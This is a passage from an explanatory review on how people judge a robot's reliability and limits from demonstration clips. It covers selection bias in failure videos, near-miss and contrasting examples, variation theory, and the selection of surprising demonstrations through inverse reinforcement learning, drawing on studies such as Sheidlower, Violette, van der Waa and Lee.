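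They recruited 112 people and excluded 11 who did not finish or who repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information. For each task, people could receive up to four facts:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- a description of how it was most likely to fail
- its success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed on a similar task.

The "estimates" were accurate because they were the measured results. Each person saw all 16 combinations of these facts, including one with no facts, each with a different task. After giving their ratings, they watched a real video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random, with the chance of a success equal to the robot's real success rate.

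All four facts made people agree more strongly that they had enough information to assess the robot. Both kinds of failure description had this effect, but success rates had a larger one. After the video, people were asked whether the information had been enough to predict what happened, and they still felt better informed.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. Failure descriptions made people feel more informed but did not significantly improve their accuracy. This is nearly the opposite of the hypothesised pattern.

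The accuracy figure needs careful interpretation because participants didn't directly predict whether the robot would succeed. Sheidlower and colleagues asked them how strongly they agreed that they were confident it would. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. The robot's average success rate across the 16 tasks was 66%, so always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time. Predicting success only on tasks with a success rate above half would have been right about 76% of the time. Participants did worse than if they had always predicted success, perhaps partly because neutral answers counted as predictions of failure.

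The failure descriptions could also hardly have helped people with this test. One warned that the robot might pick up something other than the bottle of green tea, but gave no idea how often this happened, which was in four of five attempts. The descriptions might well have helped if people had been asked what would go wrong. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses more detailed expectations of this kind.

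### Why failures mislead people about how often

A description of a robot's failures doesn't show how often it succeeds, but a set of clips can suggest the wrong success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 out of 100 attempts, and a video shows five of its successes and five of its failures. A viewer who takes the ten clips as typical will expect the robot to succeed 50% of the time, which is 40 percentage points too low.

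The error comes from how the clips were chosen. The video includes 5 of the 90 successes, or 1 in 18, and 5 of the 10 failures, or 1 in 2. Any given failure was therefore nine times as likely to appear as any given success. The robot's real odds of success are 9 to 1, and this selection turns them into even odds:

odds in the video = 9/1 × (1/18) / (1/2) = 1

A viewer who knew both selection rates could undo the bias by counting each success 18 times and each failure twice, which recovers the original 90 successes and 10 failures. Viewers almost never know these rates.

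Showing only successes would also bias viewers, but by less. A viewer who sees ten successes and expects 100% overestimates the success rate by only 10 points. For a robot this reliable, a video of only successes gives a better idea of the rate than one with equal numbers of successes and failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, the balanced video would lead viewers to the correct rate, while the success-only video would lead them to overestimate it by 50 points. This probably explains part of the Frogger result, where seeing hard moments improved people's judgements of a mediocre agent but made them underrate the best one.

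Viewers also weigh some failures more heavily than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people underestimate a detection system's reliability when it misses things that look easy to spot. A video-maker who picks the most striking failures may therefore lower estimates more than the number of failures alone would. But the effect may not be general. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the easiest or the hardest ones. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

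The same experiment shows how people respond when they do know the error rate. Anthis and colleagues had the tool fail on one, three or five of ten examples, then gave people a summary of the results that included the percentage of errors. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rates, a bidder who wanted only to maximise earnings would have offered 45, 35 and 25 cents. As errors rose from one to five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while the earnings-maximising bid fell by 20. People had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so.

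Telling viewers how the clips were chosen might help. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, argue that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see clearly how a sample came about. But a warning may not be enough. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, a study of how repeated arguments sway decisions, even explicit reminders about lopsided samples do not stop people from favouring whatever they have seen most often. Giving the success rate next to the clips seems safer, since viewers then don't have to work it out. Sequeira and Gervasio similarly suggest that their own summaries include figures on overall performance and a short note on what each clip shows.

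### Betting on a robot that has failed

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured how much a single failure changes people's expectations of a robot and how quickly those expectations recover once it works again. They had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The rating counted as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to +5.

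The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. In the **slip**, the arm pushed the bottle but failed to grasp it. In the **lapse**, it reached for the bottle and froze. In the three **mistakes**, it smoothly did the wrong thing, such as putting a stapler in the bin. The table shows how much the average score changed after this video.

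| First video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: marker pen put in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: stapler put in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: reusable flask put in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Success with no failure | | +1.31 |

Slips and lapses did the most damage, but the evidence that the five failures differ is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for multiple tests). The flask result is less odd given that 42% of the people who saw only this failure thought the robot had done its job.

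When the robot recovered within the same video, the different failures no longer had distinguishable effects. This is reasonable, since people were betting on whether the bottle would end up in the bin. After everyone watched two more successes, 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People who had first seen only a failure still averaged slightly lower than everyone else, at 3.88 compared with 4.58.

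Violette and colleagues cannot say whether these bets were accurate, because a person steered the arm by remote control to act out each video and so the robot had no real success rate. A textbook rule gives some idea of what the bets should have been. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a robot is can estimate its chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

This rule gives 33% after one failure, which favours the coin, and 60% after one failure and two successes, which favours the robot. Three successes in a row give 80%. On average, people lost and regained faith roughly as the rule suggests they should, and they kept some memory of the failure. But everyone saw the failure first, and the order may matter.

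Selection bias can also make a reliable robot look less reliable than it is. A few ordinary successes can correct the impression left by a failure, and for a reliable robot they should. But a viewer whose ten clips include five failures doesn't see the long run of successes that would show how rare those failures are.

### Where a robot fails, and how

Failures are more useful for learning where a robot goes wrong. Suppose the robot that succeeds 90 times in 100 is an arm that clears tables, and it drops every glass but moves everything else safely. Three people predict whether it will succeed with each of 100 objects, ten of them glasses. The first has seen clips of five dropped glasses and five safely moved plates. She concludes that the robot fails half the time and guesses at random, so she is right about 50 times. The second has seen no clips but knows the success rate, so he predicts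 success every time and is right 90 times. The third has seen the same clips as the first but notices that the robot only drops glasses, and gets all 100 right.

People tend to connect a robot's failures with particular kinds of task. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a robot succeed twice or fail twice at one kind of task, both in a home and in a driving simulator. Their trust changed for both kinds of task, but more for the kind they had watched. For example, after watching the household robot fail to pick things up, people revised their trust in its ability to pick up other objects more than their trust in its ability to navigate a room. The study staged the failures and measured only trust, so it shows which tasks people apply their observations to, but not whether they are right to do so.

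People may apply what they learn from a failure too widely. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. Frost and colleagues noticed the same assumption when people took an agent's success in one room as a sign that it would succeed in the others. Someone who thinks this way will take a dropped glass as a sign that the robot is clumsy and worry that it will drop plates too.

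People can also learn from failures how a robot goes wrong, which is useful even if they already know its success rate. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting a vase on a shelf. An owner who knows that the robot might drop the vase can stand ready to catch it. The researchers also asked 14 people who had watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf what else they would want to know. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. That person could not tell from a success rate alone whether a failure means a broken tile or just a can left on the table.

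But people often misread what they see. When Violette and colleagues asked whether the robot had trouble physically moving the bottle, 29% of people gave an answer that did not match the video. Most of these had seen the robot freeze or handle the wrong object, and mistook this for a problem with its grip. An owner who makes this mistake might buy the robot a better gripper when it needs a better way to recognise objects.

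The same problem affects the viewer who noticed the glasses. The dropped glasses were transparent and tall, while the plates were opaque and flat, so five more clips of dropped glasses would not help her decide which property caused the drops. If she blames transparency, she will expect the arm to drop a shallow glass dish and manage a tall metal mug. If she blames height, she will expect the opposite.

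## How do near misses and contrasting examples show where a robot's behaviour changes?

A viewer who has seen an arm drop tall, transparent glasses needs to see one well-chosen success. If the arm holds an opaque glass of the same height, shape and weight, height alone can't be why it drops the others. Transparency is the only difference left, which makes the transparent glass a near miss. A tall metal mug would be a worse choice because it differs from the glasses in transparency, material and weight, and any of these might be why the arm can hold it.

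### Winston's arch

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) described a program that learned what an arch is from a few arrangements of children's blocks. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as which block supports which, and compared that network with its current model of an arch. Winston later went through the steps in *Lecture 15*, a class he gave at MIT.

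| What the teacher shows | Is it an arch? | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks with a white block across the top | Yes | A first model |
| The same blocks, but the uprights don't support the top | No | The uprights must support the top |
| The top back in place, but the uprights touch | No | The uprights must not touch |
| An arch with a red top | Yes | The top can be white or red |
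| An arch with a blue top | Yes | Any colour will do (if those three are the only colours) |
| An arch with a wedge on top | Yes | The top can be a brick or a wedge |

The two scenes that are not arches are near misses, and each narrows the program's definition of an arch, while every further arch widens it. A viewer who sees only a robot's successes is like a program given only arches, because nothing she sees can narrow her idea of what the robot can do.

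The program can draw a firm conclusion from one near miss because the two examples differ in only one respect. If the teacher had taken the top off and painted it red in the same step, the reason could have been the missing support, the colour or the two together. In general, a pair of examples that differ in d respects leaves 2^d − 1 possible explanations, which is one for a near miss, three for two differences and 31 for five.

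The number of differences between two scenes depends on how they are described. Winston's description recorded which block supports which and left out heights and blemishes, so two scenes that look different in a photograph could differ in just one kind of relation. A person watching two clips of a real robot has no such description. The light, the camera angle and the clutter on the table may all have changed, and the pair is a near miss for her only if she already knows that these changes don't matter.

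### How close should the two examples be?

Many of a robot's limits are points on a scale, such as the width of the widest cup its gripper can hold. A viewer might at first know only that this limit is between 0 and 20 cm. A video of the gripper holding a 4 cm cup and dropping a 16 cm cup would narrow the limit to a 12 cm range. A video of it holding a 7.5 cm cup and dropping an 8.5 cm cup would narrow it to a 1 cm range.

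Suppose she guesses that the limit is halfway between the two cups. If the real limit is equally likely to be anywhere between them, her guess will be off by a quarter of the gap on average, and her predictions will be wrong for cups between her guess and the real limit.

| | Held 4 cm, dropped 16 cm | Held 7.5 cm, dropped 8.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Widths still in doubt | 12 cm | 1 cm |
| Average error in her guess | 3 cm | 0.25 cm |
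| Wrong predictions, for cups spread evenly from 0 to 20 cm | 15% | 1.25% |

Both videos contain one success and one failure, so counting failures doesn't show which is better. A researcher who tested viewers only on cups as small as 2 cm or as large as 18 cm would wrongly conclude that the close pair had no advantage, because viewers can correctly predict those results from either video.

A teacher has to know roughly where the limit is to choose the close pair. If a viewer without that knowledge could test cups of any size, she might start with 10 cm and always try the middle of the remaining range. Each cup would halve the range, so she would need five to narrow it from 20 cm to less than 1 cm. A teacher who knows the limit can narrow the viewer's range about as much by showing her two cups.

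The close pair doesn't isolate the effect of width if the cups also differ in colour. Say the gripper holds a white 7.5 cm cup and drops a red 8.5 cm cup. The viewer has narrowed the limit to a 1 cm range only if colour doesn't matter, but the gripper might drop red cups of any size, or only cups that are both wide and red. A third clip with a white 8.5 cm cup would help. If the gripper drops it, width alone is enough to cause a drop, and if the gripper holds it, colour matters.

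### Variation theory

Even a pair that differs only in width leaves some doubts. The drop may have been bad luck, and the limit may be different for a full cup. Variation theory, which has guided teaching in subjects from vocabulary to chemistry, prescribes an order of examples that deals with both problems. According to the theory, learners find out which features matter by seeing some of them vary while others stay the same. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, argued that robotics should use it. For the gripper, the four steps might be:

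1. **Repetition.** The gripper picks up the same 7.5 cm cup several times.
2. **Contrast.** The width changes to 8.5 cm and everything else stays the same.
3. **Generalisation.** The width goes back to 7.5 cm and stays there, while the colour, weight and position of the cup vary.
4. **Fusion.** Everything varies, as it would in a real kitchen.

Repeating each attempt helps viewers tell a real change in behaviour from luck. A gripper that drops one cup in ten, whatever its width, has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of holding the narrower cup and then dropping the wider one. Anyone who searches hours of recordings for such a pair will almost certainly find one, and it will look just like a real near miss. With three attempts at each cup, the chance of three successes and then three drops is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1 in 1,400. This only helps if the video shows every attempt. Booth and colleagues note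 that researchers often skip repetition, although one system they reviewed, in which people corrected a robot's movements on a screen, owed much of its benefit to letting people watch the same actions again.

Generalisation means checking whether the lesson from the contrast holds elsewhere. Suppose the limit is 8 cm for empty cups but 6 cm for full ones. Someone who has seen only empty cups will confidently hand the gripper a full 7.5 cm cup, and the cup will fall. They learned the correct limit for empty cups from the near miss, but wrongly applied it to full ones.

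Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on people who teach robots or learn about them, and none followed all four steps in order. In fusion, the agent, the situation and the action all change at once. Several of the studies that show people clips of different agents used it, including those by Huang and colleagues, Amir and Amir, and Sequeira and Gervasio. Booth and colleagues suggest using contrast and generalisation before fusion, which might prevent the confusion that Sequeira and Gervasio noticed when their clips were too varied.

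Their paper is a review, so it gives reasons to try the sequence on robots but no evidence that it works there. The evidence it cites comes mostly from classrooms. In one study, students learned to solve statistical word problems from either one example or three. Students did best with three examples that told different stories but had the same mathematical structure, and those who knew the least mathematics benefited most. In another study, students who had studied a wide variety of geometry problems did better on new problems than students who had studied problems similar to each other. The students who had studied the wider variety also reported less mental effort, which doesn't fit the idea that more useful examples have to feel harder.

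Dragan and Srinivasa came closer to a test with robots. As Booth and colleagues describe it, people watched a robot arm move towards various goals, then tried to identify its movement among three options. Watching the arm made people more accurate, but by less than the researchers had expected. The training was generalisation without contrast, because the goals varied while the policy stayed the same. The three options came from different policies, so people did not see a contrasting style of movement until the test. Booth and colleagues think people might have learned more if they had seen the contrast earlier, which is plausible but untested.

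### Putting the two cases side by side

A near miss is useless if the viewer doesn't notice the difference. People find differences by matching up the corresponding parts of two cases, which psychologists call structural alignment, and they do this more easily when they see both cases together. Booth and colleagues cite research in which mathematics students learned more from comparing examples side by side than from seeing them one after another. In a course on negotiation, novices who compared two cases were better at applying the lesson to a new one than novices who studied the same cases separately. Asking them to describe what the cases had in common helped most. (Students who practise several kinds of problem mixed together, which psychologists call interleaving, also get more chances to compare them.)

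Robot studies often make it harder than necessary for people to compare behaviours. In some methods for training agents, people choose which of two clips they prefer, but the clips begin and end in different states, so a viewer can't easily tell whether a clip looks better because of the agent's choices or because of where it started. In one study, the published figures overlaid several paths with the same start and end, but participants had watched the robot follow the paths one at a time and had to remember them, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation.

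To help people choose between two agents, Amitai and Amir ran both in parallel, found states in which they chose different actions, and showed what each agent did next. Both clips in a pair start from the same state, so viewers can see exactly where the agents' policies differ. Reels of each agent's most important moments, picked separately, may have no situation in common.

Alignment also limits how close a near miss should be. Cups of 7.95 and 8.05 cm would locate the change in behaviour to within a millimetre, but they look identical on video, and a viewer who sees the gripper hold one and drop the other would probably conclude that it drops cups at random. Booth and colleagues mention a related problem in preference studies, where people could not say which of two behaviours they preferred when they could not see the difference. Printing the widths on the screen would solve this for cups,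 but a difference with no simple name is harder to label.

A viewer could in principle supply the missing half of a pair from memory. The program in *Combining progressive alignment and near-misses to learn concepts from sketches* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) can do this. When it receives a new example of a concept, it searches for similar cases that are not examples and treats them as near misses. Unlike Winston's program, it doesn't need a teacher to present the two together. But according to Booth and colleagues, people are bad at recalling cases that share a structure with the one in front of them, so a designer shouldn't rely on viewers to think of last week's success when they see today's failure.

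### Typical examples and criticisms

Another way to summarise a system is to show a few prototypes, which are its most typical cases. The weakness of prototypes is that they leave out whatever is unusual. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed in 2016 that summaries should add "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method scores each case x by

gap(x) = average similarity of x to all cases − average similarity of x to the prototypes

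and looks for cases where the gap is far from zero in either direction.

Suppose the table-clearing arm's 100 objects are 45 mugs, 45 plates and ten glasses, and the prototypes are one mug and one plate. For simplicity, two objects have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

| Object | Similarity to all 100 objects | Similarity to the prototypes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
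| Mug | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Plate | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Glass | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The glass has the largest gap, so it becomes the criticism. A viewer who sees it learns that the arm has to handle more than mugs and plates, and if the arm drops the glass, she also learns where it fails.

A criticism differs from a near miss, though. The score doesn't depend on what the arm does with the object, so the method would pick the glass even if the arm handled glasses perfectly. A glass also differs from a mug in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Criticisms are useful for finding cases to examine, and a near miss can then show which difference changes the arm's behaviour.

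Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) show in *AIDE* that a set of similar examples may teach a reader little. When they used a standard method to explain why a filter had classed a text message as spam, it returned four other spam messages, all much alike. A reader learns from these that similar messages were spam, but not what would have made this one acceptable. The researchers' own method adds influential examples from the opposite class. They also describe a problem with collecting examples near the dividing line between two classes. Mislabelled and ambiguous cases strongly influence where that line falls, so simpler methods keep presenting them as explanations, and a reader who compared the message with a mislabelled one would learn a distinction that doesn't exist.

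People may still prefer the typical examples. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested both kinds on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a program tries to recognise it. When the program failed, some users saw typical drawings of what they had been trying to draw, while others saw drawings from other categories that resembled their own. A user whose bicycle wasn't recognised would see either other people's bicycles or, say, spectacles that looked like their drawing.

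Users who saw typical examples felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable, even though it had just failed. After seeing neat drawings of bicycles, some of them may have blamed their own drawing. The comparisons did not always improve people's opinion of the program. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that the comparisons sometimes exposed its limits and may have surprised people.

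These results are ratings, so they test only the part of the hypothesis about felt understanding. They don't show whether either group could predict which drawings the program would recognise. Even the part about felt understanding is uncertain, because comparisons that fail to raise ratings don't necessarily lower them. The study does show why a designer who relies on ratings might drop the comparisons without finding out whether they taught people more.

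### A test of contrasting explanations

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured both felt understanding and prediction. They invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, and recruited people without diabetes to imagine that they were patients. The system followed simple rules. For example, it advised a higher dose above 26 °C or after less than six hours of sleep, and a lower dose before more than 17 minutes of exercise.

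In the first experiment, 45 people each saw 18 situations with the system's advice. The rule group also read what the system had based its advice on and what would have changed it, in the form "if the temperature were above this value, the advice would be different". The example group also saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had proved correct. A third group saw only the advice. Everyone then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and said which of three factors had decided it.

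| Compared with no explanation | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Identifying the deciding factor | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Felt understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No significant difference |

Rules made people feel that they understood the system and helped them say which factor it was using, but did not significantly improve their predictions. This is closer to the reverse of the hypothesised pattern. Across all participants, felt understanding was essentially unrelated to correct predictions (correlation −0.007). The contrasting examples had no clear effect on any measure.

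This experiment is not enough reason to dismiss contrasting examples. Each group had only 15 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who saw no explanation already identified the deciding factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the advice was too easy to work out. They also think that 18 situations may have been too few for people to infer a threshold from examples.

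The examples may not have been close enough either. To illustrate the method, van der Waa and colleagues describe a day at 8 °C, when the system advises a lower dose. They compare it with a day at 7 °C, when the advice is the same, and a day at 31 °C, when it is different. A patient who reads this learns that temperature matters but not where the advice changes, because the threshold could be anywhere between 8 °C and 31 °C. The 4 cm and 16 cm cups in the gripper example are too far apart in the same way.

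In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the system made mistakes because three of its thresholds were slightly off. For example, it applied its temperature rule only above 31 °C, when the correct threshold was 26 °C, so it went wrong on days in between. People first practised on 18 situations, 12 of which came with correct advice, and found out after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the advice and any explanation in front of them.

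People who saw examples followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001), and so did people who saw rules (p = 0.049, after van der Waa and colleagues left out one unusual participant). Neither group made significantly more correct decisions, so the explanations did not clearly help people tell when the advice was wrong.

The choice of contrast may help to explain this. In each explanation, the advice had been correct in both past situations. Such a pair can show when the system switches from a lower dose to a higher one, but not when its advice becomes wrong. A near miss that showed this would have paired a day at 25 °C, when the advice was correct, with an otherwise identical day at 27 °C, when it was wrong. People did learn about the mistakes from feedback on their own decisions, but they were never shown a mistake beside the most similar success.

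### Situations and paths that never happened

Recordings of a robot may not contain the near miss a viewer needs. The passenger from the start, whose car stops at an empty crossing, might wonder whether it stopped for the crossing or for something else on the road. The ideal comparison is the same road at the same moment without the crossing. If the car drives on in that scene, the crossing made it stop. A real drive is unlikely to include that scene, so someone has to create it.

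Olson and colleagues used a generative model, a program that produces new images like the ones it learned from, to study trained agents. They aimed to find a state that closely resembles a real one but in which the agent chooses a different action. Booth and colleagues point out that, in the terms of variation theory, the policy stays fixed while the state varies.

A made-up state may be impossible, such as a car halfway through a wall, and the agent's behaviour there is of little interest. The generative model may also change more than the feature the viewer notices. If it removes the crossing and slightly shifts a distant car, the viewer will credit the crossing with an effect that the car may have caused.

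*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) avoids impossible situations by comparing paths instead of single states. The agent's real path and an alternative path start from the same state, and the alternative follows actions the agent could have taken. The viewer sees both paths and the average reward each receives. The method is meant for agents that learned their reward function from human behaviour and may have learned it wrong.

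In Wehner and colleagues' illustration, a car that drives straight receives a reward of 4 and a car that swerves receives 2. The swerving car also gets closer to the next lane, as they mention, so a viewer might infer that the reward function penalises swerving when it may instead penalise being close to the next lane. Showing the reward for a car that drives straight but close to the line would separate the two effects.

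Wehner and colleagues choose pairs by a weighted score. A pair does well if

- the two rewards are very different
- the two paths are similar
- the pair adds something to the pairs already shown
- the paths split at a critical state
- an agent with this reward function might plausibly take the alternative path
- both paths are short.

A pair of similar paths with different rewards is something close to a near miss. The two requirements conflict, because a small change in a path usually changes the reward only a little. The best pairs are those where a small change in behaviour has a large effect on the reward.

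Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescuer in a burning building, with a neural network standing in for a human viewer. After training on pairs of paths, the network predicted the rewards for new paths more accurately, though not perfectly. This shows that the pairs contain useful information, but not that a person could extract it. The researchers generated 1,000 pairs, many more than anyone would sit through, and a test without human viewers couldn't measure whether people feel that they understand.

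A real viewer would also care which alternative she saw. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that someone who asks "why this?" usually has a particular alternative in mind. The passenger wants to know why her car stopped instead of driving on, so a comparison with swerving might score well without answering her question. Choosing the right contrast requires information about what she expected, which is one reason some researchers use a model of the learner's beliefs to pick demonstrations.

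## What happens when a robot shows people what they do not expect?

In their 2022 study with the delivery robot, Lee and colleagues modeled what viewers believe and tested whether people learned more from demonstrations that contradicted their likely expectations. They recorded both how much effort the demonstrations took and how well people predicted the robot's behavior afterwards, so the study bears more directly on the hypothesis than most.

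### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The model starts from the way people routinely infer preferences from choices. If a colleague walks past the nearest café every morning to buy coffee further away, people conclude that she prefers the other coffee by enough to justify the walk. According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. *The Child as Econometrician* explains how children infer these preferences with one assumption, that people pick the option they value most.

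Inverse reinforcement learning likewise assumes that a robot takes the path with the highest total reward. Once the viewer roughly knows the reward weights for mud, recharging and steps, she can work out the best path in a new place and predict that the robot will take it.

Not everyone reasons like this. An earlier study, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), invited participants to comment on how they had learned. One described weighing up what was worth doing, while another described memorising patterns and matching them to the tests. Two people independently sorted the comments, and both found about three times as many resembling reward inference as imitation. Narayan likewise found that 15 of the 25 people who had to explain their answers reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, and these people generally predicted the robot best.

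### What one demonstration rules out

A path's total reward is the number of mud patches, recharges and steps along it, each multiplied by its weight. If the robot takes one path when it could have taken another, its own path must be worth at least as much:

w · (robot's counts − alternative's counts) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results.

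Take the robot's two-step detour round a patch of mud. Compared with going straight through, it has one mud crossing fewer and two steps more, so

−w(mud) + 2 × w(step) ≥ 0

Each step subtracts 1 point, so w(step) is −1. The weight of mud must then be −2 or lower, which means mud subtracts at least 2 points.

Now suppose that the only way round another patch takes four extra steps, and the robot goes straight through. Its path has one mud crossing more than the detour and four steps fewer:

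w(mud) − 4 × w(step) ≥ 0

The penalty for mud is therefore at most 4 points. The true penalty is 3, and the viewer has narrowed it to between 2 and 4 after two demonstrations.

Each inequality keeps the possible weights on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the behaviour equivalence class of the demonstrations, which is the set of all reward functions under which the robot's actions would still be the best choice. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the underlying result to Ng and Russell (2000) and point out that infinitely many reward functions fit any such behaviour. For example, doubling every reward, so that the robot lost 6 points for mud and 2 for each step, would not change how it acts. The viewer can therefore learn only the ratios between the weights, which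 are all she needs to predict the path.

### Why the viewer's alternative matters

The inequality compares the robot's path with an alternative that the viewer supplies. If she concludes from the two-step detour that the robot always avoids mud, she will expect it to take the four-step detour too. Comparing that detour with the path the robot takes gives her the upper limit of 4.

Another viewer might have guessed, after seeing the two-step detour, that the penalty for mud was 2.5 points. He expects the robot to go through the mud, and it does. The path he predicted is the same as the robot's, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and rules out nothing. He could still learn the upper limit by thinking of the detour himself, but in the model he compares the robot's path only with the one he predicted.

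The standard method of inverse reinforcement learning generates alternatives to the robot's path by changing one action and letting the robot behave optimally from there, without modeling what the viewer expects. Lee and colleagues object that some of these alternatives would never occur to a person. In the delivery task, for example, one alternative avoids mud at first and goes through it later, which no set of weights would produce. The method can also leave out the alternative the viewer has in mind, so it may misjudge how much a demonstration would teach her.

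There is evidence that people who see a robot do something, such as avoid mud, conclude too quickly that it always does so. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) showed people examples of a simulated car's driving, then asked them to pick its path from four options in new situations. Some people had seen the car use one strategy, such as merging in front of another car, but never the opposite one. They tended to assume that the car always used the strategy they had seen, and did worse than if they had seen neither. The examples' coverage mattered more than their number, which had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

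### Choosing the next demonstration

Brown and Niekum devised a way to find a very small set of demonstrations from which a machine can learn everything it can about the rewards, but this works less well for people. In the 2021 study, 54 people saw demonstrations that carried low, medium or maximum information for a machine. People tended to find the demonstrations less informative when they carried more information (correlation −0.28). They also didn't learn more from them. Average accuracy was 67%, 65% and 61%, with no significant difference.

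The 2022 method therefore measures information against what the viewer is likely to believe:

1. Start with all the weights that the viewer might believe. Lee and colleagues assumed only that people knew steps cost something.
2. Draw a sample of beliefs from this set.
3. For every demonstration the robot could give, work out which path each sampled belief predicts, and which weights the comparison would rule out.
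4. Show the demonstration that shrinks the set the most.
5. Remove the weights it rules out, and repeat until no demonstration would shrink the set further.

Lee and colleagues measure the size of the set as an area on a sphere. Only the ratios between weights matter, so they scale every list of weights to the same length, which places the possible weights on the sphere's surface. With only two weights, mud and steps, the sphere becomes a circle and the area becomes an angle. A viewer who knows only that the robot prefers fewer steps starts with half the circle, or 180°. Seeing the two-step detour narrows this to 26.6°.

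Suppose the computer now samples five beliefs, in which the penalty for mud is 2.5, 3.5, 5, 8 and 20 points. The table compares three possible next demonstrations, each with one patch of mud.

| Extra steps needed to go round | What the robot does | Beliefs that predict something else | Angle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Goes round | None | 26.6° |
| 4 | Goes through | 5, 8 and 20 | 12.5° |
| 10 | Goes through | 20 | 20.9° |

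The method picks the demonstration with the four-step detour. Repeating the two-step detour would teach the viewer nothing, and the ten-step detour would surprise only someone with an extreme belief about mud.

### Predicting which tests are hard

Lee and colleagues use the same model to measure how difficult a test is. They take the set of weights that the viewer might believe and find how much of it would lead her to the right answer. The test is harder when this part of the set is smaller.

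Take a viewer who knows only that mud and steps both cost something, which leaves a quarter of the circle.

| Test | Right answer | Cost of mud that gives this answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch with a four-step detour | Through | 4 or less | 84% |
| A patch with a two-step detour | Round | 2 or more | 30% |
| Both patches on one route | Round one, through the other | Between 2 and 4 | 14% |

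The overlap is 100% in every row for someone who has fully understood both demonstrations, so a test that is hard for one viewer can be easy for another.

Participants' scores fitted the measure well. They got 71% of the medium tests right, between the 86% for easy tests and the 40% for hard ones. It is less clear that modelling beliefs improved the measure. The 2021 version ignored them and looked only at how large a range of weights would produce the right answer, and it separated the tests about as sharply, with scores of 89%, 68% and 36%. (One of the three games was different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

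### What the 2022 study found

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and excluded four for extremely low scores. Everyone learned about robots in three grid games, one of which was the delivery game. In another, the robot lost different amounts for crossing two kinds of tile. In the third, it could pick up a skateboard, after which it lost less for each step. Coloured shapes stood in for mud and the other objects so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects.

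Participants watched five or seven demonstrations in each game, replaying them as often as they liked, and then drew the robot's path in six new settings. About half saw demonstrations that the new method had picked to contradict their likely beliefs. The others saw demonstrations from the 2021 method, which uses the standard one-action alternatives and moves gradually from less to more informative examples. In theory, both sets narrowed down the weights equally by the end, so any difference should come from the choice and order of examples, not the total information.

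| | Surprising demonstrations | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on hard tests | 44% | 37% | 0.048 |
| Correct on easy tests | 83% | 90% | 0.002 |
| Correct overall | No significant difference | | 0.49 |
| Rated mental effort | Higher | Lower | 0.03 |
| Rated informativeness | No significant difference | | 0.08 |

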